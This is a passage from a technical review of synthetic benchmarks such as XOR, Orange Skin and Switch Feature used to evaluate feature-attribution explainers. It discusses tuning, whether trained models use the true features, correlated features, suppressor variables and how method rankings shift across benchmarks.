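| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 69 / 31 | 43 / 57 | 85 / 15 |
| Syn4 | 80 / 22 | 44 / 65 | 83 / 32 |
| Syn5 | 75 / 26 | 53 / 57 | 90 / 29 |
| Syn6 | 83 / 17 | 53 / 47 | 91 / 9 |

L2X can detect the XOR interaction with enough data. Its 30% result reflects how it was trained. Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X all found both features with the same 10,000 points, so the data contained enough information, but L2X did not extract it with these settings.

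L2X may have mainly needed more training rather than more data. A full run, including the explanations, took three seconds, compared with 79 minutes for INVASE. If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, a training set 100 times larger also meant 100 times as many updates to the network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

L2X's training target may also have differed. In the 2018 method, L2X learns from the probabilities that a trained network outputs. Ellinson and colleagues don't describe a separate model for L2X, so it presumably learned from the labels, which are very noisy on XOR.

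The extra data helped other methods much less. SHAP's TPR on Syn1 rose from 64% to 98%, probably because the model it explained had learned the rule better. LIME's rose only from 19% to 24%, and on Syn6 it stayed at 51%, so LIME's failures seem to come from the method itself rather than a lack of data.

"SHAP" also refers to different algorithms in the two comparisons. The 2018 comparison applied Kernel SHAP to a neural network. The 2026 comparison applied Tree SHAP, a fast version for decision trees, to XGBoost, which combines many small trees. Ellinson and colleagues tried both versions and kept Tree SHAP because it did better. This favored a competing method, but it meant SHAP was explaining a different model from the other methods.

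### Tuning with and without the answer key

The penalty in INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek limits how many features are selected, much as k does, so choosing it separately for each dataset can also reveal information about how many features matter. Oosterhuis and colleagues used three different penalties for INVASE across the six datasets and three for REAL-X. They set k to 1 for L2X on Syn1, so it could find at most half of the true features there. Ellinson and colleagues used one penalty per method for all six datasets in their main comparison.

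On real data, users don't know which features are relevant, so they would usually choose the penalty that gives good predictions while selecting few features. For INVASE, however, Ellinson and colleagues report that the penalties with the best predictions, 0.45 and 0.95, would have led to worse feature selection than the 0.1 they used, which came from the original paper.

The effect was much larger with 89 added noise features, for a total of 100 features. INVASE was run with a penalty of 1.2, which looked best from its predictions, and again with 0.6, which was best according to the answer key. On Syn1, the F1 score was 0 with the first penalty and 100 with the second, so INVASE found the right features only when the answer key was used to choose the penalty. On Syn6 the choice hardly mattered, with scores of 84 and 85. Hide&Seek scored 70 there, so its lead in the main comparison doesn't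 hold for every number of noise features.

Each of these comparisons comes from a paper that introduced one of the methods being compared. Researchers usually know best how to train their own method, so it can score higher even if they don't mean to favor it. It is therefore useful to check whether competing groups get similar results. On Syn1, Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6, the TPRs for SHAP and LIME in the 2019 and 2026 results differ by at most about 5 percentage points. On Syn4 and Syn5, LIME's TPRs differ by 9 to 13 points, but the gap almost disappears with k = 4 in the 2026 test, so the earlier test probably used that value. INVASE's scores also agree closely, except that its TPR on Syn4 fell from 99.8% to 90%.

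*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* takes the scores for all competing methods from the INVASE paper and runs only its own method, so it can't provide such a check. Any difference in the data or k between the two papers would look like a difference between the methods.

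## Whether the trained model uses the true features

SHAP's score on Syn1 rose sharply when Ellinson and colleagues used more data to train the model that SHAP was explaining. The earlier score was therefore probably lower at least partly because of the model.

The 2018 benchmark takes the true features from the rule that generated the data, while SHAP, LIME and gradient methods explain a trained model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth" that correspond to this difference. The first is the set of features that produced the label, and the second is the set that influenced the model's prediction, even if the model learned the wrong relationship. An explanation method is meant to identify the second set, but the benchmark scores it against the first.

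The trained model uses the true features only if training worked. Chen and colleagues write that they can "safely assume" that each network captured the important features and ignored the noise features, "based on its error rate", but they don't give the error rates for these datasets.

### What an error rate can show

The inference is that the network uses the true features and ignores the others. The first part is easier to support. The table compares the exact rule's accuracy with that of the best possible model that ignores some of the true features, assuming that the labels are sampled randomly.

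| Dataset | Exact rule | Best model that ignores some true features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 63% | 50%, ignoring X1 or X2 |
| Orange Skin | 82% | 77%, ignoring one of the four |
| Nonlinear additive, as printed | 99.6% | About 99%, ignoring X2, X3 and X4 |

On XOR, even a 40% error rate, which would be poor in most settings, is good evidence that a network uses both true features. A model that ignores either one can beat 50% accuracy only by luck, and on 10,000 test points luck typically changes accuracy by about half a percentage point.

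The trained model may not use the true features on every data point. Suppose a network applies the XOR rule only where X1 and X2 are both more than 0.5 away from zero, and guesses at random everywhere else. It guesses on 62% of the data points but still gets about 60% accuracy, because the labels of those points are barely predictable anyway.

Accuracy is also good evidence on Orange Skin, where leaving out even one true feature costs about five percentage points.

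Under the additive rule as printed, high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses all four features. A model that uses only X1 and predicts from the sign of −sin(2·X1) picks the same label as the full rule for about 99% of data points. The two disagree only when the sine term is small enough for the other three terms to outweigh it. This happens about 1% of the time, because those terms add up to about 3.2 on average, while the sine term ranges from −100 to 100. A network with a 1% error rate might therefore be using only X1, or using all four features and placing the class boundaries slightly wrong. If it uses only X1, a perfect explainer would report one relevant feature, and the other three would be counted as missing under the answer key.

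The published code uses sin(0.2X) instead, and with those constants the two models disagree on about 6% of points. Accuracy is then a better guide to whether a model uses the true features, but only if you know which version generated the data.

It is much harder to show from an error rate that the network ignores the noise features. For example, if a network's log-odds on XOR are X1·X2 + 0.1·X7, the extra term lowers its accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice on 10,000 test points. But the slope for X7 is 0.1 everywhere, so gradient saliency ranks X7 above a true feature whenever X1 or X2 is within 0.1 of zero, which is 15% of the time. Adding the same term to Orange Skin lowers accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points, and X7 again outranks at least one true feature for 15% of points. In both cases the explainer's score drops even though it has described the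 network correctly.

A tester could check directly whether a network uses X7 by shuffling its values between data points. The shuffle would change this network's log-odds by about 0.11 on average, and would have no effect on a network that ignored X7. The generating rule also gives the exact probability for every point, so the tester can compare the network's outputs with those probabilities instead of the noisy labels. Both checks take a few lines of code and are far more informative than the error rate.

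### Replacing the network with the exact rule

A tester could skip training and give the explainers the generating rule itself. The formulas for XOR and Orange Skin each fit on one line, and software can compute their gradients just as it does for a network.

Changing a noise feature now has no effect, so its gradient is exactly zero. On XOR, X1's gradient is zero only if X2 is zero, and vice versa. On Orange Skin, a true feature's gradient is zero only if that feature is zero. The true features are almost never exactly zero, so gradient saliency ranks them above all the noise features for almost every data point. Gradient times input does too, because the product of two nonzero numbers is never zero.

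In the 2018 results on XOR, DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X beat the two gradient methods. With the exact rule, both gradient methods would have reached the best possible median rank of 1.5, so their worse ranks must have come from the network's errors. The gap between DeepLIFT and saliency shows how differently the two methods respond to small flaws in a network, not that gradients can't handle interactions. This difference is useful to know because real networks have flaws too.

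SHAP would do just as well on the exact rule. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a tester can evaluate them all and avoid sampling error. LIME would still make some mistakes because it fits its linear model to random points, so a noise feature can get a nonzero coefficient by chance.

For the additive dataset, the gradients also give a perfect ranking in theory, but in practice the tester needs to compute them from the log-odds rather than the probability. When the log-odds are 80, the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed gradient of the probability is zero for every feature.

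On Switch Feature, by contrast, gradients can fail even when they are taken from the exact rule instead of a trained network. The rule is a weighted average of the two branches' probabilities, and at X1 = −3 the Orange Skin branch has a weight of about 0.000000015, so the slopes of the four inactive features are tiny. But the active additive branch usually gives a probability so close to 0 or 1 that the slopes of its features are far smaller, often around e^(−80). With the printed constants, gradient saliency therefore ranks the switch first, the four inactive features next and the four active features last for most points in the additive branch. The true features then have a median rank of 7, which is worse than chance.

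Running every explainer on both the exact rule and the trained network would separate the explainer's errors from the network's. If an explainer fails on both, the network isn't the cause. If it fails only on the network, the network's flaws are at least part of the cause, and the next step is to check whether the explainer described those flaws correctly.

DeepLIFT passes its scores back through a network's layers, so it can't run on a formula alone. But X1·X2 equals ((X1 + X2)² − (X1 − X2)²)/4, so a network with two hidden units that square their inputs can compute the XOR log-odds exactly, and four such units are enough for Orange Skin.

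### Explainers trained on the labels

When INVASE and REAL-X learn from the labels, they don't depend on a separate network, so the true features are the right target for them. They can still miss those features because of too little data or poor training, but those errors come from the methods themselves.

A table that lists SHAP next to INVASE therefore compares different things. SHAP's score depends on both how well the model learned the rule and how well SHAP describes the model. If the model uses X7 but the rule does not, a perfect SHAP explanation includes X7 and scores lower for it, whereas if INVASE includes X7, the error is in its own selection.

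L2X can learn from a network's outputs, as in the 2018 test, or from the labels. It inherits the network's mistakes only if it learns from the outputs. A fairer comparison would train INVASE and REAL-X on the network's outputs too, so that every method explained the same model.

### Other assumptions behind the answer keys

Many explainers rely on assumptions about the data or the model that hold for some of the datasets and fail for others.

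| Assumption | XOR | Orange Skin | Nonlinear additive, as printed | Switch Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features are independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One small set of true features | Yes, two | Yes, four | Four in the key, but one nearly suffices | Five per point, depending on the branch |
| The probability changes gradually | Yes | Yes, with a slope of at most about 1 | No, the slope reaches about 50 | Only in the Orange Skin branch |
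| Effects add up in the log-odds | No | Yes | Yes | Only within a branch |
| Zero is a neutral replacement value | Yes, it gives 0.5, the average | No, all zeros give 0.018 and the average is 0.44 | Not quite, all zeros give 0.73 and the average is 0.51 | For the switch, yes: zero is midway between the branches |

The only assumption that holds in every dataset is that the features are independent. This guarantees that no noise feature can substitute for a true one, and it makes SHAP's use of random draws to fill in absent features valid. Neither would hold if the features were correlated.

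The last row matters because many methods "remove" a feature by setting it to zero. This is harmless on XOR. On Orange Skin, a feature's square is smallest at zero, so setting a true feature to zero always pushes the prediction towards label 0. At the earlier point, X1 = 2, X2 = 1, X3 = 0.1 and X4 = 0, setting X1 to zero lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.73 to 0.05. Averaging over the possible values of X1 instead lowers it only to 0.16.

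L2X also replaces unselected features with zeros, but its predictor trains on these inputs and can learn to treat the zeros as missing values. A network trained only on complete data points gets no such training, so it will treat a zero as an ordinary value.

### Smooth models and stable explanations

One line of research uses these datasets to study whether similar data points get similar explanations. It also relies on the assumption that the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

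A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Neural networks rarely have a useful constant that holds everywhere, so *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* uses a weaker version, in which the limit has to hold only for a certain share of the pairs of points within some radius r of each other. "Astuteness" applies the same idea to explanations. It is the share of nearby pairs whose explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the points.

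The main theorem for SHAP is that if the network meets the limit L for a given share of pairs, SHAP meets the limit λ = 2·√d·L for almost the same share, where d is the number of features. With ten features, λ is about 6.3 times L.

The proof for SHAP sets absent features to zero, so the network also has to be smooth at points with some features zeroed out. For RISE, which scores a feature by the average prediction over random subsets that include it, the proof covers only networks that meet the limit for every nearby pair. For explainers that remove one feature at a time, the paper says that no extra assumption is needed, but its proof assumes that removing a feature doesn't make two predictions differ more. On Orange Skin, removing a feature can increase the difference. For example, if two points have X1 = 3, X2 values of 1 and 2, and zeros for the remaining true features, both have a probability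 of label 1 above 0.99. Setting X1 to zero changes those probabilities to 0.05 and 0.50.

The experiments covered Orange Skin, the additive dataset and Switch Feature, but not XOR. For each dataset, the researchers trained four models on a million points: a two-layer network, a four-layer network, a linear classifier and a support vector machine. They measured astuteness over a range of λ and summarized it as a score from 0 to 1. The results for SHAP on the two-layer network were as follows:

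| Dataset | Measured astuteness | Lower bound predicted from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Skin | 0.954 | 0.369 |
| Nonlinear additive | 0.978 | 0.618 |
| Switch Feature | 0.998 | 0.945 |

The measured score was above the predicted bound in every combination of dataset, model and explainer, so the results agreed with the theorems, but the test wasn't very demanding. The radius r was the median distance between two data points, so half of all pairs counted as "nearby". For ten standard normal features, that distance is about 4.3, while the stripes in the printed additive rule are only 1.57 wide. Two points 4.3 apart can easily be several stripes apart, and there is no reason to want similar explanations for them.

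A high astuteness score also isn't evidence that the explanation is right. SHAP's highest astuteness on Orange Skin, 0.994, came from the linear classifier, which can't learn the dataset's rule. When a model predicts nearly the same thing for every point, its explanations are also nearly the same. The paper warns that robustness can conflict with correctness.

The Switch Feature result looks suspicious for the same reason. The lower bound depends only on how smooth the model is, and its value of 0.945 is almost the same as the 0.950 for the linear classifier on Orange Skin. A network that had learned Switch Feature should be much less smooth, since nearby points in the additive branch often have opposite, near-certain labels. The most likely explanation is that the network had learned little of the rule. The paper reports accuracy only for two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, so readers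 can't check this against the network's error rate.

Forcing a network to be smoother made its explanations more stable but reduced its test accuracy. Under the stronger of the two constraints, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10. On a synthetic dataset, a drop like that would mean that the network had moved away from the rule that generated the labels.

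With LIME's default bins, two points on either side of a bin edge can get quite different explanations no matter how close they are, and the paper concludes that this version of LIME isn't astute for any model.

*Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2024) extends the bounds to LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over points near the input) and integrated gradients (which averages them along a straight line from a reference input). All three bounds divide by the smallest distance between two data points. For continuous features like those in the 2018 datasets, that distance can be arbitrarily small, so the bounds don't limit how much explanations can change. The theory also assumes an infinitely smooth network, while most of the experiments use ReLU networks, whose output is made of flat pieces joined at sharp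 edges.

The paper's XOR problem has only two features, so there are no noise features for an explainer to rank wrongly. On a two-layer ReLU network, LIME was the most stable of three explainers, scoring 0.89 out of 1, against 0.78 for SHAP and 0.76 for integrated gradients. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function, raised the score for integrated gradients to 0.86. These figures deserve some caution because the paper's text and table disagree. For one comparison, the text gives 0.99 for SHAP and 0.79 for integrated gradients, while the table gives 0.78 and 0.70.

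### The objection to answer keys for trained models

Faber and colleagues made the general objection in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a paper on graph neural networks. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with four features in *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for testing explainers. The labels depend only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model could use C and D and still be very accurate, and an explainer that correctly reported C and D would then score zero.

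*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises two more problems. The model may be a weak predictor that uses an entirely different rationale from the ground-truth explanation, and some existing ground-truth explanations are so easy that picking nodes or links at random recovers them.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found what looks like a real case of models classifying accurately without using the true features. They trained three kinds of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and the best model of each kind reached 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test data. In one dataset, each graph contains either a house-shaped group of nodes or a ring of five nodes, and the answer key lists the nodes in that shape. But the graphs with houses also have slightly more links per node, 2.08 on average compared with exactly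 2 for the graphs with rings. A model can therefore classify every graph by counting links, without finding either shape. Two of the other datasets allow the same shortcut.

One kind of network seems to have used the number of links. Fontanesi and colleagues scored explanations of this network on the house-and-ring dataset, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two explainers scored about 0.77 against the intended key, but both scored 1 against a new key based on the number of links. For another kind of network, integrated gradients scored 1 against the intended key and 0.41 against the new one.

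This reasoning is partly circular because the evidence about which rule a network used comes from the explainers under test, though two different explainers are unlikely to both score perfectly by coincidence. Counting the links shows that a second rule exists without relying on any explainer, and that is enough to show that 100% accuracy doesn't prove a network learned the intended rule.

### How far the reply works

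Baer (2026), who presents *xaitimesynth*, a package for generating synthetic time series, describes a common assumption that a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer adds that this assumption can fail if the generation process leaves an unintended difference between the classes.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds, which they draw from the same distribution for all six. Their networks reach about 99% test accuracy. They conclude that the networks must be using the shapes, since the backgrounds can't help tell the six kinds apart.

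The 2018 datasets make it even harder for a model to predict the label without using the true features. The noise features are independent of everything else, so the problem with A, B, C and D can't arise. Any function of the noise features alone is also useless for predicting the label, so the model can't rely on a statistic like the number of links per node.

But the reply shows only that an accurate model uses at least one feature in the answer key. The model may not use all of them, as the additive rule shows. The shapes have the same problem, because the key marks every pixel of a shape, while a network might recognize a triangle from one corner. The model may also be influenced by features outside the key, since an uninformative feature can still slightly affect an imperfect network's output.

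Agarwal and colleagues try to guarantee that a model trained on their synthetic data uses the true features. Their generator produces well-separated clusters of points with independent features, and a randomly chosen set of features determines the label in each cluster. They prove that the most accurate possible model on such data will use those features. However, real training doesn't produce the most accurate possible model, and the theorem doesn't establish how far a nearly perfect model might depart from using the true features.

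The synthetic data in *OpenXAI* also resemble Switch Feature. The features that affect a point's label depend on its cluster, so the features that identify the cluster act as switches. The 2018 answer key for Switch Feature always includes the switch, but the *OpenXAI* key often omits it because it lists only the features that affect the label within the cluster. An explainer that always reports the switch would therefore score better on Switch Feature than on *OpenXAI*.

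### Hand-built models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid the training problem by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network follows a known rule exactly. They pair each network with matching synthetic data. The idea comes from unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small piece of behavior. For comparison, they also train ordinary networks on the same data.

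The table gives the average squared error of the attributions for three of their rules. In "interacting features", a true/false feature changes the weight of another feature, much as a switch does. In "conflicting features", one feature can cancel another's effect. In "Boolean OR", the output is true if any input is.

| Explainer | Interacting: hand-built / trained | Conflicting: hand-built / trained | Boolean OR: hand-built / trained |
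|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.352 / 0.180 |

The results on interacting features support the objection. DeepLIFT and the two gradient methods make no errors on the hand-built network but some on the trained one, so a tester with only the trained network would have blamed the methods for the network's flaws. Both Shapley methods make almost the same errors on both networks, so those errors don't come from training. They may partly reflect a different definition of importance, because the answer key measures what happens when a feature is replaced by a reference value, usually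 zero.

With conflicting features, by contrast, the gradient methods and DeepLIFT do worse on the hand-built network than on a trained one, even though the hand-built network follows the rule perfectly. Lee and colleagues suggest that when one feature cancels another in this network, a hidden unit switches off and its gradient drops to zero, so both features get a score of zero. A trained network probably spreads the same behavior over many units, so less of the signal disappears.

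Two networks can follow nearly the same rule and still get very different explanations from a method that uses their internals, so a hand-built network tests such a method on only one way of implementing the rule. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. The problem is smaller for black-box methods, which use only a network's inputs and outputs.

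Hand-built networks are very useful for catching bugs. On one rule where some features can't affect the prediction, DeepLIFT should have given those features no importance, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that Captum, a popular software library, applied in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. With a trained network, the error could much more easily have been blamed on the training.

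### Interventions on the model

Another remedy keeps the trained network and changes the ground truth used to score explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate a feature's true importance by removing it and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. They take the method from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which a researcher can cleanly delete a beak or a wing, and extend it to tables, time series and black-and-white images. If the model relies on the wrong features, the new ground truth counts those features as important, so an explainer that reports them gets a perfect score.

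On the 2018 datasets, this key would differ from the original even if the network were perfect. The original key for Orange Skin lists X1, X2, X3 and X4 as equals. At the Orange Skin point used above, replacing X1 with zero lowers the probability of label 1 by 0.69, replacing X2 lowers it by 0.23, and replacing X3 lowers it by 0.002. Replacing X4 has no effect because it is already zero.

The numbers also depend on the replacement value, and removing features one at a time can miss features the model uses. If a model outputs true when at least one of two inputs is true, and both are true, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero.

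More fundamentally, this key is itself an explainer. Several existing methods score a feature by removing it and measuring the change in the prediction, and one that used the same replacement value as the key would get a perfect score by definition. SHAP would score lower because it measures something slightly different. An intervention-based key solves the problem of the badly trained network, but it builds one definition of importance into the evaluation.

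## Whether results carry over to other data and models

A tester can change the features in Syn1 to Syn6 while keeping the rules. Ellinson and colleagues did this in two experiments, one with correlated normal features and one with records of real credit-card customers. If a method's score depended only on the rule, neither change would affect it much.

### The same rules with correlated features

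In the first experiment, every pair of the eleven features had the same correlation, which rose from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Hide&Seek consistently had the highest F1 score averaged over the six datasets. Its lead therefore doesn't require independent features, at least when all pairs are equally correlated.

A correlation of 0.9 between features makes the prediction problems very different, even though the formulas stay the same. In Syn1, X1 and X2 have the same sign for 86% of data points instead of half. The noise features also become useful predictors, but choosing them still counts as a mistake. For example, if the noise feature X7 equals 2, the expected value of X1·X2 is 3.33, compared with zero when the features are independent.

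The table gives the percentage of points for which each method selected the switch feature, X11, averaged over one run each on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| SHAP | 81 | 82 | 97 |
| INVASE | 55 | 79 | 84 |
| L2X | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| LIME | 18 | 34 | 88 |

LIME's large apparent improvement may not mean that it has become any better at recognizing a switch. When all the features are strongly correlated, X11 also predicts the others. In Syn4's Orange Skin branch, for example, a large X11 makes large values of X3 to X6 likely, so a model could use X11 as a substitute for them. LIME may be detecting that use of X11, and its score would be the same as if it had detected the switch.

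Hide&Seek's result is more informative because correlation could have brought back its leakage problem. The method replaces hidden values with random ones drawn independently of the other features. At a correlation of 0.9, many of these replacements are inconsistent with the other features, and a predictor could in principle learn to recognize them. The detection rate of 99.4% suggests that the predictor didn't learn to do this.

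### Real credit-card data

In the second experiment, Ellinson and colleagues took a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers with 23 features and generated new labels from the Syn rules, using age as the switch feature. If the rules follow the paper's list of features, Syn1 multiplies the credit limit by one monthly bill, and Syn2 adds up the squares of four consecutive monthly bills.

The experiment covered three methods. These are their median F1 scores over 20 runs:

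| Rule | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

When the features were independent, INVASE, Hide&Seek and REAL-X all found every true feature in Syn2. On the credit data, INVASE still found them all, but Hide&Seek found only 67% and REAL-X 49%. Hide&Seek still scored highest on Syn4 to Syn6, though its scores were much lower than with independent features.

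A plausible explanation for the Syn2 result is that a customer's bills are usually similar from one month to the next, so a model can estimate the sum of four squares from three of the bills, or from neighboring months that the rule doesn't use. About a quarter of Hide&Seek's selections were wrong, and some may well have been those neighboring bills. This doesn't explain why INVASE chose exactly the right four, since its penalty should also have favored dropping a nearly redundant bill.

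Choosing a method by its predictive performance would have led to the wrong choice. On Syn2, Hide&Seek predicted the labels best and INVASE worst, with AUROC scores of 0.885 and 0.863. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random point with label 1 above a random point with label 0.) On the customers' real defaults, where nobody knows the true features, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.770 and 0.771.

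The experiment can't show that correlation alone caused the changes, because the credit data also have more than twice as many features as the original datasets, and bill amounts aren't normally distributed. Bill amounts also correlate far more strongly with each other than with the customer's age, whereas all pairs of features in the first experiment were equally correlated.

### Why the order of methods can change

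An average score combines several abilities, and the choice of datasets determines how much each one counts. INVASE's main weakness, leaving out the switch feature, doesn't lower its scores on Syn1 to Syn3. A benchmark with five switching datasets and one non-switching dataset would favor Hide&Seek over INVASE more than the current mix does.

Adding noise features also changes how the methods rank. With 100 features instead of 11, L2X's F1 score is between 2 and 10 on all six datasets, while LIME still scores 100 on Syn2. REAL-X overtakes Hide&Seek on Syn4, 68 to 66, but drops to 48 on Syn1.

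Large differences between methods have carried over better. Ellinson and colleagues also wrote a rule for California housing data that switches between three regions based on longitude. Hide&Seek scored 88, INVASE and REAL-X 83, SHAP 74, LIME 56 and L2X 52. The methods ranked in roughly the same order on the original switching datasets.

The breast-cancer test gives weaker evidence because the correct explanations aren't known. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked the genes ESR1 and CCNB2 highest, and earlier research had linked both to the disease. LIME ranked them fifth and seventh, and L2X had neither in its top ten. These two methods also did poorly on the synthetic data, but agreement with earlier research doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model.

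### Redundant features have several right answers

When features are independent, a model cannot use a noise feature in place of a true one. Real data often contain features that are nearly copies of each other, such as income before and after tax, and a model can use either or both.

Ayad and colleagues tested this with labels that depended only on X1. When X1 and X2 were perfectly correlated, a decision tree and a random forest both predicted every label correctly. The tree's built-in importance measure gave X1 all the importance, while the forest's split it 49% to 51% between the two features. Both results can accurately describe their models, because the tree never used X2 and the forest used both features.

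Their answer key sets X2's importance equal to its correlation with X1, so two perfectly correlated features should share the importance equally. An explainer that correctly gave X2 a score of zero for the tree would be marked wrong.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a general version of this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are nearly interchangeable, and a bank trains a credit model twice with different random seeds. The first model relies more on income, and the second more on the ratio.

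1. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other.
2. A stable ranking puts them in the same order for both models.
3. A complete ranking always puts one above the other, so it can't avoid the conflict by declaring a tie.

No ranking can meet all three requirements if equally good models can rely on the features in opposite orders. An explainer can still be right about one particular model, but the theorem is a problem for tests that score explanations of many retrained models against one fixed ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the features are interchangeable.

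When features are correlated, two versions of Shapley values also give different scores. Suppose a model outputs X1, where X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1. If absent features are drawn independently of the known ones, X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0. The other version draws absent features from their distribution given the known ones, so knowing that X2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, and the scores become 0.55 for X1 and 0.45 for X2.

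Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when features are independent. The features in XOR, Orange Skin and Switch Feature are independent, so these datasets can't be used to tell which version a program calculates. The first version is better for finding out what the model uses, and the second for finding out what can be learned about the outcome from the features.

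### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable alone carries no information about the label, but it helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which one sensor measures a signal plus a disturbance, x1 = s + d, and a second measures only the disturbance, x2 = d.

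If the signal is 2 and the disturbance is 5, the sensors read 7 and 5. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. A model that does this has weights of 1 and −1, so a gradient method gives both sensors equal importance, although the second sensor measures only the disturbance.

The second sensor is still very useful. Suppose s and d are independent standard normal variables and the label is the sign of s. A model that uses only x1 is right 75% of the time, a model that uses only x2 is right 50% of the time, and a model that uses both is always right.

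Whether an explanation should include x2 depends on the question. It should if an engineer wants to know which sensors the model needs. But a doctor looking for the part of the brain that shows signs of epilepsy should not be directed to an unaffected area that the model uses only to cancel noise.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) agree with the doctor in *XAI-TRIS*. They count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label or the designers built one in. The second condition is needed because X2 in XOR, like x2 here, is useless alone but informative with a partner. The two cases differ in how the data are generated. In XOR, the label is generated from the features, so the rule uses every feature that helps predict it. In the sensor example, the signal comes first and reaches only one of the sensors.

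Clark and colleagues built image datasets that contain suppressors. Each image is 64 pixels square and shows shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. In their XOR task, every image has a T and an L. In one class the two shapes are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker. In one version they blurred the noise so that it is similar in nearby pixels. The model can then use a background pixel to estimate the noise covering the shape beside it and subtract that noise.

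Across 16 explainers and three kinds of model, popular methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge detectors, which don't use the model. Explanations also differed greatly between kinds of model. The scoring mainly penalized importance assigned to pixels outside the shapes, because a model may need only some of a shape's pixels.

The edge detectors did well partly because the shapes have sharp outlines. Their advantage disappeared when Gjølbye and colleagues tested them on brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges.

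Gjølbye and colleagues also added a suppressor to a numerical XOR. The label is the sign of s1·s2, and the features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. A perfect model calculates (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3). At s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and d = 0.5, its slopes for the three features are 2, 1 and −1, so the suppressor, x3, looks as important as x2. LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all gave x3 substantial importance.

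Their own method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear explanation like this one and measures how each feature varies with the explanation's output. Here the output is 2·x1 + x2 − x3, which simplifies to 2·s1 + s2. The disturbance cancels out, so x3 gets a score of zero. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the image version of XOR, but with shapes in random positions on a blurred background, it was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse. The settings for all the methods were tuned against the true shapes, which someone explaining a real model couldn't do.

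### Rankings in other benchmarks

By 2021, researchers had evidence that no single ranking of explainers holds everywhere. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, which lets testers vary the data, the correlation between features, the model and the score.

On an additive dataset adapted from the L2X paper, with a correlation of 0.5, the breakDown method ranked first on monotonicity, which checks the effect of adding features in order of importance. It ranked last on correlation with the exact Shapley values, which was slightly negative. Its lead on monotonicity means little, since it scored 0.562 and random numbers scored 0.525.

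Results also depended on the correlation between features and the model being explained. LIME's faithfulness score, which compares feature scores with the effect of removing each feature, fell by up to about 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. This measure replaces a removed feature with values predicted from the others, so correlation affects the measure itself as well as the explainer's task. Another method, MAPLE, did much worse on a decision tree than on a linear model or a neural network.

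*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five explainers on three synthetic tasks and two real datasets. Its new method, also called AGOP-IxG, is a version of gradient times input that keeps only the directions in which the model's output varies most across the training data. The synthetic columns below show rank correlation with the true importance scores (higher is better). The real-data columns show accuracy after deleting the top-ranked features and retraining (lower is better).

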